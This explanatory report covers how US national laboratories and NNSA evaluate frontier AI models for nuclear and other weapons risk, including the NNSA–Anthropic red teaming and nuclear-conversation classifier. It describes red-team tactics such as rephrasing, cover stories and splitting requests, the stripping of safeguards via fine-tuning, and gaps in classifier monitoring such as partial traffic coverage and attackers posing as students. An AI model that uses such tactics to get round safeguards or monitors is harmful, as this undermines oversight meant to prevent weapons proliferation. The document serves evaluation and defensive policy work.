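# The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories as Sites for AI Safety Testing and Research

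## What the national laboratories are and why AI testing came to them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, a network that grew out of the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Their staff design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and operate particle accelerators and giant lasers that few universities could afford. Since 2023 the federal government has also used the laboratories to test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could help someone make a nuclear, radiological or chemical weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that maintains the weapons stockpile and works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism, is responsible for the nuclear part of that work. The laboratories also build and use AI for science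 and weapons engineering.

### Who owns and runs them

At all but one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, the government owns the site and a contractor (a university, a company or a joint venture of several) employs the staff and runs the laboratory. The department's *2024 corporate overview* traces this arrangement to the Second World War and the years after it, when the government wanted to keep control of fissile material but also needed university scientists and industrial firms. A University of Chicago company runs Argonne, near Chicago, and Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, in New Mexico (National Laboratory Directors' Council, 2021). The government itself runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

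The other 16 are federally funded research and development centres, a legal status that Gallo (2026) describes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress. Their contractors are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, which helps them recruit scientists. They may also see far more sensitive government data and private suppliers' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor. In return, they must work objectively, stay free of conflicts of interest, and never use their privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These terms matter to an AI company deciding whether to give a laboratory an unreleased model.

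Each laboratory answers to one DOE office, its steward. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*, the Office of Science oversees ten, from Fermilab, which has a single purpose, to Argonne, which works across many fields. NNSA oversees three, and other offices oversee the remaining four.

The three NNSA laboratories work on nuclear weapons. Lawrence Livermore, in California, and Los Alamos design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, based in New Mexico, engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. Because the United States no longer conducts explosive nuclear tests, all three depend heavily on computer simulation to judge whether ageing weapons still work. Much of their work is secret. The Office of Science laboratories mostly do open research, publish it, and let outside scientists use their machines. The two groups' work overlaps, though. Oak Ridge,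 in Tennessee, began as part of the bomb project and still does national security work, but it is now an Office of Science laboratory. It houses Frontier, which in 2022 became the world's first exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second).

### Restricted Data

Most classified US information is secret because an official decided it should be, but nuclear weapons information is classified by default. The Atomic Energy Act protects a category called Restricted Data, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The definition also covers data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate energy, but excludes anything the government has declassified. New information that fits the definition is treated as classified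 until the Director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it.

Read literally, this would cover much of nuclear engineering, so the Code of Federal Regulations sets out which information is presumed open and which is presumed secret. It presumes that basic physics and chemistry are open, along with civilian power reactors (though not uranium enrichment), the general effects of nuclear explosions, and the properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure. It presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret, as are the behaviour of materials inside a nuclear explosion and the details of the critical steps in making nuclear material. Roughly, the rules protect the engineering detail needed to turn an outline into a working device.

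A person needs a DOE clearance to see Restricted Data. The two kinds are L and Q. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* compares the background check for an L to the one other agencies use for Secret clearances, and the check for a Q to the one for Top Secret. The department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than other classified information, so even Secret Restricted Data requires a Q.

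The secrecy can also apply to work that never drew on government files. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and Zhang and Henderson apply it to AI models in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government later dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine and its reach remains uncertain. Under DOE's own rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. Still, the parallel with language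 models is close, because much of what they do is combine scattered public facts into something more useful.

### Why a company cannot mark its own nuclear test

An AI company that wants to know whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon needs questions about the protected details, an answer key, and someone to grade the answers, all of which are hard for it to get.

Staff without clearances do not know which details matter, so they cannot be sure of asking the right questions. The right answers are Restricted Data, which the company cannot lawfully obtain for them, and its physicists might create Restricted Data by working the answers out themselves. Hiring a consultant with a clearance would not solve the problem. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature,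 because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. An authorised reviewer must also check anything they write that may contain Restricted Data, and would classify an accurate answer key.

None of this makes it a crime to write a nuclear quiz. The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* depend on a person's state of mind. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation can bring life imprisonment. If the person only had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years. That second test may be easier to meet than it looks. As Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* case, the judge largely assumed reason to believe once the article looked harmful, and an AI company that has publicly warned about nuclear misuse of its models would struggle to plead ignorance.

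A company on its own therefore cannot tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. A model may produce a fluent page of dimensions and materials for a weapon component. The page is a serious leak if the numbers are right and useless if they are wrong, but a reader without the secret answers cannot tell which. The company also cannot measure whether its next model is more or less dangerous. It could have the model refuse everything that sounds nuclear, but that would shut out students, reactor engineers and doctors who use isotopes.

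Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described nuclear evaluation as "challenging for a private company acting alone". *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, likewise attributes the difficulty to heavy regulation and the sensitivity of the information, and mentions continuing uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a company can hire academic specialists to write and mark much of a test.

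### The kinds of test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it will do when asked, or how well its safeguards work. The term covers several methods, and it is easy to mistake a result from one for a result from another.

**Knowledge questions** are the simplest kind of test. Testers ask a model a fixed set of questions and check its replies against an answer key. A harmless example would be the density of uranium at room temperature, which DOE presumes to be unclassified. These tests are inexpensive, and testers can repeat them on every new model and compare the scores. A high score shows that the model has the facts, but not that a novice could act on them. A low score may only mean that the model declined to answer. If the questions leak into training data, the scores are of little use.

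Outsiders can write good question sets on nuclear subjects other than weapon design. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios by international relations experts, with 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 each on arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. It measures which policies models recommend, and the recommendations varied by model and by domain. This work doesn't require a clearance, but it doesn't test whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon.

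In **red teaming**, experts act as attackers. They rephrase requests, invent cover stories, split a forbidden request into innocent pieces, and follow up on anything the model reveals. For example, if a model has been instructed to keep a cake recipe secret, a tester might ask for it as a poem, then as a shopping list, then as a correction to a faulty recipe. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure proves little, since a more skilled or more patient tester might have succeeded. Two teams' results are also hard to compare. On nuclear topics, the red team must also know the right answers to tell whether it has succeeded.

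**Uplift studies** measure how much further people get with a model's help than with other available sources. Researchers might ask two groups of beginners to plan a gearbox repair, one with the internet and the other with the internet and a model. Mechanics would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Such studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, but they are slow and expensive, and therefore rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, had reported one. The participants, eight to ten per group, had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can shift the result, and someone with a good plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

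**Safeguard tests** examine a model's protections: its training to refuse, its filters and the monitoring of its users. A shop that forbids its customer-service chatbot to give legal advice might send it 200 disguised legal questions and 200 ordinary ones about deliveries, then count how often it gives legal advice and how often it refuses an ordinary question. The result applies to the product as the company runs it, against the tricks the testers tried. It does not show what the model could do for someone who had removed the protections, which anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can attempt. Developers therefore tend to report how well the safeguards work separately from what the model can do without them, as Anthropic did in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

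One of those protections is a **classifier**, an AI system that sorts text into categories, here harmless and worrying conversations, much as a spam filter sorts email. It needs its own test, in which testers run it on examples with known labels and count the misses and false alarms. Excellent results on both counts can still mislead, because worrying conversations are so rare. Suppose ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag nine or ten dangerous conversations along with about 10,000 innocent ones. A good score on a balanced set of test examples is therefore a poor guide to how much work the human reviewers will face.

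### What the laboratories bring, and what they lack

The scarcest resource the laboratories offer for AI testing is people who hold security clearances and know the answers to the test questions. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

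The laboratories also give those people the facilities they need. If a tester types a question containing Restricted Data, or a model answers correctly, the exchange is classified and has to stay on a classified computer. Los Alamos has shown that large commercial models can run on one. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes their installation on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory's scientists use for classified research. Staff in the wet laboratories handle chemicals and living cells, and can find out whether written instructions work. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* mentions earlier work with Los Alamos on biological risk. Scientists can check a model's physics against measurements from large experimental facilities, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility,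 where lasers compress small fuel capsules until the fuel fuses.

The laboratories have no power over AI companies. Presidential orders gave DOE its testing role, but an order to a department does not oblige a private company to hand over a model, so companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is outside DOE. If a company declines, the laboratories can test its public product like any other customer, but they cannot demand an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. They do not need a company's agreement to test models with freely downloadable weights, since anyone can run those.

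The Atomic Energy Act gives the government some reserve powers. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer on suspicion that its model discloses nuclear secrets, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a release that was about to break the law. These powers cover only Restricted Data and depend on prior suspicion, so they are a poor substitute for routine testing. Zhang and Henderson also point out that informal contacts with the government may serve a few large companies but leave smaller developers without a clear route to an evaluation.

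### AI at the laboratories before 2023

The laboratories had years of experience with AI by then, but nearly all of it was in making AI useful. In fiscal year 2019 the three weapons laboratories began a joint machine-learning programme to shorten the weapons design cycle and improve the surveillance of ageing warheads. Well over a thousand researchers took part in two rounds of workshops, in 2019 and 2022, and the second round led to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, published in 2023. The report set out six uses of AI, among them fast approximations of slow physics simulations, large models trained on scientific data, robotic laboratories, and automated programming. One of its most ambitious goals was to cut the time needed to produce the first unit of a new weapon, which was then more than a decade. ChatGPT reached 100 million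 users while the report was being prepared, and the department responded with remarks on the "associated risks to society" of such models and the laboratories' responsibility to help address them. The report also predicted a need for "extensive and rigorous evaluation suites", mainly to check that scientific models gave correct results. None of its 19 chapters was about whether a member of the public could use a commercial chatbot to build a weapon.

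## The orders and agreements that gave the department a testing role

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave DOE the job of testing AI models for weapons risks. Over the next 13 months, the government added an agreement between DOE and the Department of Commerce, a national security memorandum, and an interagency taskforce. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The taskforce is still at work, but the status of the agreement and the memorandum is uncertain.

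### Executive Order 14110

The order gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to plan the department's AI evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing). The department then had to carry it out as far as the law and its existing budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, proliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat.

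The tools also had to work on "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", meaning models somewhat better than those of 2023, because a test that only just challenges one year's models may be useless for the next year's. Biden limited the work to guarding against the listed threats and told DOE to develop guardrails for models as well as tests. The department had to use existing tools where it could and consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators as appropriate.

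Trump's revocation ended these instructions but did not automatically cancel what DOE had built under them. In another order that month, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, Trump told officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. A test for nuclear knowledge could remain in place if officials saw no conflict.

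### The agreement with Commerce

The Department of Commerce also had a testing role, through the US AI Safety Institute it had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DOE and Commerce divided the work in a *Memorandum of Understanding*. DOE's under secretary for science signed it on 22 July 2024, and the director of NIST signed last, on 22 August.

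Under the agreement, DOE leads both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations for chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control, but DOE also performs its own classified and unclassified chemical and biological evaluations. Both departments can test a model before or after its release.

Commerce also leads the negotiations with AI companies over access to their models, for DOE's tests as well as its own. A company that wants a nuclear evaluation would therefore talk first to a Commerce office that does not run them. DOE agreed to make its best effort to provide time on its supercomputers when Commerce asked, and to brief Commerce staff on classified results if they had the right clearance and a need to know.

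These are statements of intent, and the agreement creates no legal obligations. It also transfers no money, so each department pays its own costs. It runs for five years from the last signature, until August 2029, and either department can leave on 30 days' notice. The departments made it under their own statutory powers, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not end it. It is unclear whether either department has since withdrawn.

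### The National Security Memorandum

Biden issued much more detailed instructions on 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He made CAISI the main point of contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and put it in charge of unclassified testing before release, except for nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

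The Department of Energy described its new duties in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). It was to "lead, via NNSA, the safety testing and systematic evaluations" of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, on behalf of the whole government. It was also to "coordinate across the U.S. government on assessments of chemical, biological, and other threats". The two roles differ because Restricted Data, a category in secrecy law, covers nuclear weapons but not pathogens or nerve agents.

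For nuclear testing, the memorandum amounted to a specification for a permanent testing service:

- computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats
- automated evaluations, which NNSA would update regularly
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models to these facilities quickly and securely, whether they belonged to the government, to a company, or were free to download

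The last item matters because a company's unreleased model is among its most valuable property. The company's lawyers will want to know who can copy the weights, who is liable for a leak, and whether the company will get the model back from a classified computer.

NNSA was to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). A fine-tuned model may output information that is hard to get from the original. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can fine-tune, and for models that someone might steal.

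The memorandum set DOE these deadlines for testing:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA receives it |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | With the Department of Homeland Security and CAISSI, write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
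| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Start a pilot project to support classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Send the President an assessment of the nuclear and radiological results |

All of these dates fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and it is unclear which of them DOE met.

The yearly assessment had to summarise each evaluation and recommend any corrective action, including steps to stop a model from disclosing Restricted Data. DOE also had to judge whether its own methods were good enough. For the chemical and biological roadmap, the three agencies had to consider how to prevent anyone from misreading the tests as weapons development. The United States has signed treaties that ban both kinds of weapon, and other countries could suspect a violation if they learned of a secret government project to test how well an AI model can plan a nerve-agent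 attack.

Besides testing, Biden gave DOE two tasks to build capability. It had to consider large-scale AI whenever it planned new computing facilities, and within 180 days it had to start a pilot project on training and running frontier-scale AI with computers and data in several places.

### TRAINS

On 20 November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. Members work together on new evaluation methods, joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The areas they cover include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National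 Institutes of Health.

DOE brought ten of its 17 laboratories into the U.S. AI Safety Institute's taskforce. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the three weapons laboratories along with Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. It sets no deadlines for them and assigns them no particular tests.

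TRAINS has outlasted the administration that created it. NIST reported in a May 2026 note that the taskforce had continued to expand and had participants from more than ten agencies. It is not clear how many of the ten laboratories still take part or how much testing they do for it.

It is also unclear from official documents whether the National Security Memorandum is still in force. The memorandum is a separate directive, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel it. But Biden issued it to fulfil a requirement of that order, so it probably fell under the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. NIST's announcement still describes TRAINS as putting the memorandum into practice, but this is weak evidence that it remains in force, because NIST left the 2024 wording unchanged when it added its 2026 note.

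### CAISSI under Trump

The Trump administration kept the testing centre but changed its emphasis. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) told its staff that the centre would remain industry's main contact in the government for testing.

The centre's second change of name followed an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies were to say "super intelligence" instead, and the President's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The centre was using CAISSI by 28 October, when the name appeared in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

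The centre's duties have changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among those duties voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nuclear weapons are not among the examples, which fits the division of labour from 2024. CAISSI develops and conducts evaluations with DOE and other agencies. It also compares American systems with foreign ones, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and opposes foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

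Between the two renamings, in July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan acknowledged that the most powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommended that the centre lead evaluations for these risks in partnership with developers and other agencies. The new administration therefore accepted the main reason for the 2024 arrangement, even though it had revoked the executive order behind it.

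The centre also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

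DOE does not appear to be a party to these agreements or to any other testing agreement announced in 2026. It could still take part, because the agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may participate in the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A nuclear test would almost certainly involve NNSA and its laboratories.

### The route from company to laboratory and back

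Together, these documents describe how a model should get from a company to the laboratories and how the results should get back. There is good public evidence for the early steps but much less for the later ones.

The company must first agree to testing, and five large developers have signed agreements with CAISI. CAISI then arranges access to the models. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

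For a nuclear evaluation, NNSA must next receive the model or access to it. Commerce has agreed to negotiate that access, and the 2024 memorandum called for the technical and legal means to transfer the model. It is unclear whether any model has reached NNSA through CAISI. NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk, but through a partnership with the company, so those tests don't show that the route through Commerce works.

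Experts at the laboratories would run the automated tests and the red teaming, on a classified computer where necessary. The 2026 agreements permit testing in a classified environment, but they do not show whether or how often it has happened.

The memorandum gave every agency 30 days after finishing an evaluation to share the results with CAISSI, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could do significant harm to public safety, CAISSI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", which is some evidence that this last step happens for CAISSI's own tests. Secrecy rules limit what developers can learn from nuclear tests. NNSA could tell a company without cleared staff that its model had failed, and perhaps in which broad area, but could not show it the correct answers, so the company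 would have to fix a fault without seeing exactly what it was.

After that, the company decides what to do. None of these documents allows DOE or CAISI to hold back a release because of a bad result.

### Executive Order 14409 and the turn to cyber

Trump's main order on testing frontier models, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), is about hacking. He signed it on 2 June and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting several other officials, whether a model crosses a secret threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

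The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company in the framework can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

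The order does not mention the Department of Energy, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". It names NIST only as a body to consult. DOE's omission is a little surprising, because the order lists local utilities among the organisations that need better cyber defences, and energy security was one of the six subjects on which Biden had told DOE to build tests. But the 2024 memorandum had already given classified cyber testing to the NSA, so Trump did not take this work away from DOE. He also did not assign nuclear, chemical or biological testing to anyone else.

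In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) cited a White House official who said that the agencies had completed the framework by its deadline and were discussing the next steps. But the White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the design partly because of its secrecy. The Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that outside experts cannot catch mistakes, which makes the results less credible. The public also cannot tell how a firm qualifies as a trusted partner, so Liu wants NIST to publish criteria.

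To address the first problem, Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, the legal category to which 16 of DOE's 17 laboratories belong. The Department of Defense would designate some of these centres as third-party assessors, and cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

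The four centres that Liu names are a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. None is a DOE laboratory. The list is sensible for cyber testing, since all four have done AI and cybersecurity work and already know the agencies involved. They may be independent of AI companies, but they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. DOE's laboratories would be more independent of the NSA, but some have partnerships with the AI companies, which would weaken their claim to have no stake in the outcome.

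The same objection applies to nuclear testing, where it is harder to answer. NNSA would write the questions, score the answers and, under the 2024 memorandum, report on whether its own methods were adequate. An outside assessor would need access to Restricted Data, and NNSA's own laboratories employ most of the people who know enough about weapon design to check the scoring. The nearest thing to an independent check may be review by a second laboratory, as Livermore and Los Alamos have long reviewed each other's weapon designs.

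## Testing Claude for nuclear weapons risk

NNSA's best-documented testing of an AI model is its work with Anthropic. It began in April 2024 as red teaming, in which NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. The findings are secret. In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that flags worrying nuclear conversations between Claude and its users. Anthropic published the classifier's first test results, but they come from a few hundred invented prompts. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and it is unclear whether the partnership has continued.

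### The red teaming

Anthropic disclosed the work in November 2024, seven months after it began. Axios reported that NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot programme running through February 2025. Anthropic later described itself as the first frontier developer to work with NNSA and the national laboratories in this way.

The testers worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in one before. The setting let NNSA's specialists draw on Restricted Data in their questions and follow up on promising replies.

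Wendin Smith of NNSA described the aim broadly, as testing whether AI can generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic did not release the findings. The public record does not appear to show how many people took part or whether they had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Even a good result would be hard to interpret without knowing which version they used, since Claude might have been able to answer but refused.

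The pilot also came late for at least one of the models. Anthropic disclosed the programme five months after launching Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. By then, a bad result could have led Anthropic to add protections or withdraw the model, but not to delay the launch.

### How the partners built the classifier without sharing secrets

After a year of red teaming, NNSA had a good idea of what a worrying conversation with Claude looks like. Anthropic needed that knowledge to watch for such conversations among its users. But NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic called bridging this gap the most challenging part of the project, ahead of the technical work. The partners proceeded in five steps:

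1. NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless.
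4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels it expected.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the partners repeated the cycle.

This can work because a classifier does not need to know the answers to the questions it flags. Assessing a weapon design requires knowing secret details, but someone who knows which subjects matter and how people with ordinary reasons discuss them can often recognise a weapon designer's questions. Similarly, a bank can teach its call centre staff which questions are suspicious without telling them how to open the vault.

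Anthropic was limited to the knowledge that NNSA could share. Some questions may be revealing because few people know that they matter, and NNSA could not put those on the list without disclosing their importance. Outsiders cannot tell how many such questions the list omits.

The classifier labels conversations as concerning or benign. In August 2025 Anthropic described it as "an experimental addition" to its safeguards and said it monitored a percentage of Claude traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) likewise mentions a limited amount of traffic. Neither source gives the percentage, which limits how many dangerous conversations the classifier can catch. If it covered a hypothetical 10% of conversations, chosen at random, it would miss about 90% of the dangerous ones even if it labeled every conversation it monitored correctly. It would be more likely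 to catch a user who had many such conversations.

It is also a little unclear what happened to a conversation after the classifier flagged it. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company*, reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations, but Anthropic's own account covers only flagging and further review. The difference matters because a mistaken block leaves a student or a reactor engineer without an answer, while a mistaken flag takes some reviewing time.

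### The test behind the 96% figure

The test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which most reports quoted as "96% accuracy". Axios first described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but later corrected its story to say they were harmful prompts that the classifier had labeled benign.

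Anthropic did not give the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but its figures imply that about 73% were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and errors made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the roughly 220 harmful ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 80. The test therefore cannot rule out a false alarm rate of about 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms per million conversations if it applied to all of Claude's traffic. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the partners would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts and no false alarms. However,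 most real conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and should be much easier to label than the test prompts.

The prompts may also have been too easy. Anthropic acknowledged that they were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". The partners refined the classifier after seeing how it did on synthetic prompts, and Axios reported that Anthropic used such prompts for both training and testing. It is unclear whether the company kept some back for the final score. If it did not, the score is probably too high, because the classifier was tested on prompts that had been used to improve it.

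### Why accuracy does not settle usefulness

The table shows the effect of different false alarm rates in the earlier hypothetical case, where ten in every million conversations are worrying and a classifier catches 95% of them.

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
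| 0.01% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 0% (flags nothing) | 0 | 0 | none | 99.999% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there are about 10 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to open more than 100 flagged conversations for each one that mattered, even though the classifier is 99.9% accurate. The program in the last row labels every conversation harmless. It has the highest accuracy in the table, but it misses every harmful conversation.

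Accuracy is misleading here because it counts all errors equally. When almost every conversation is harmless, it mostly measures how a classifier treats harmless ones. Nearly three quarters of the prompts in Anthropic's test were harmful, so the 96% figure mostly measured how many of those the classifier caught. That figure would change with a different mix of prompts, even if the classifier stayed the same. The detection rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on the mix in this way, so they are more useful.

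Whether 1,000 false alerts per million conversations is too many depends on how Anthropic reviews them. It puts flagged conversations through a step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which has more context because it looks at several conversations together. Two imperfect filters can work well together if they make different mistakes. Suppose, again for illustration, that this second step dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept all the true ones. Human reviewers would then see about ten false alerts and ten true ones per million conversations, which is a manageable load.

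Anthropic gave one example of this working, from a period when nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events, and the summarisation step correctly identified them as harmless. The episode also suggests that false alarms come in bursts, because many people ask about nuclear weapons in the same week. An average rate would therefore understate how many false alarms need review on the busiest days.

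There is less evidence about true alerts. In Anthropic's example, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that its own red teamers sent Claude as part of routine testing, without knowing that the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test, but the red teamers were not trying to look innocent. A weapons scientist working for a foreign government would probably pose as a student or a reactor engineer. Anthropic's account gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

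### The Frontier Model Forum and other developers

Anthropic presented the partnership as a "blueprint" for other companies. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the Forum's programme on nuclear risk, in which member companies work with outside specialists in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament. They are trying to agree on threat models (accounts of who might misuse a model, and how), evaluations and protective measures. Their concerns include weapon design and attacks on sites that process nuclear or radiological material.

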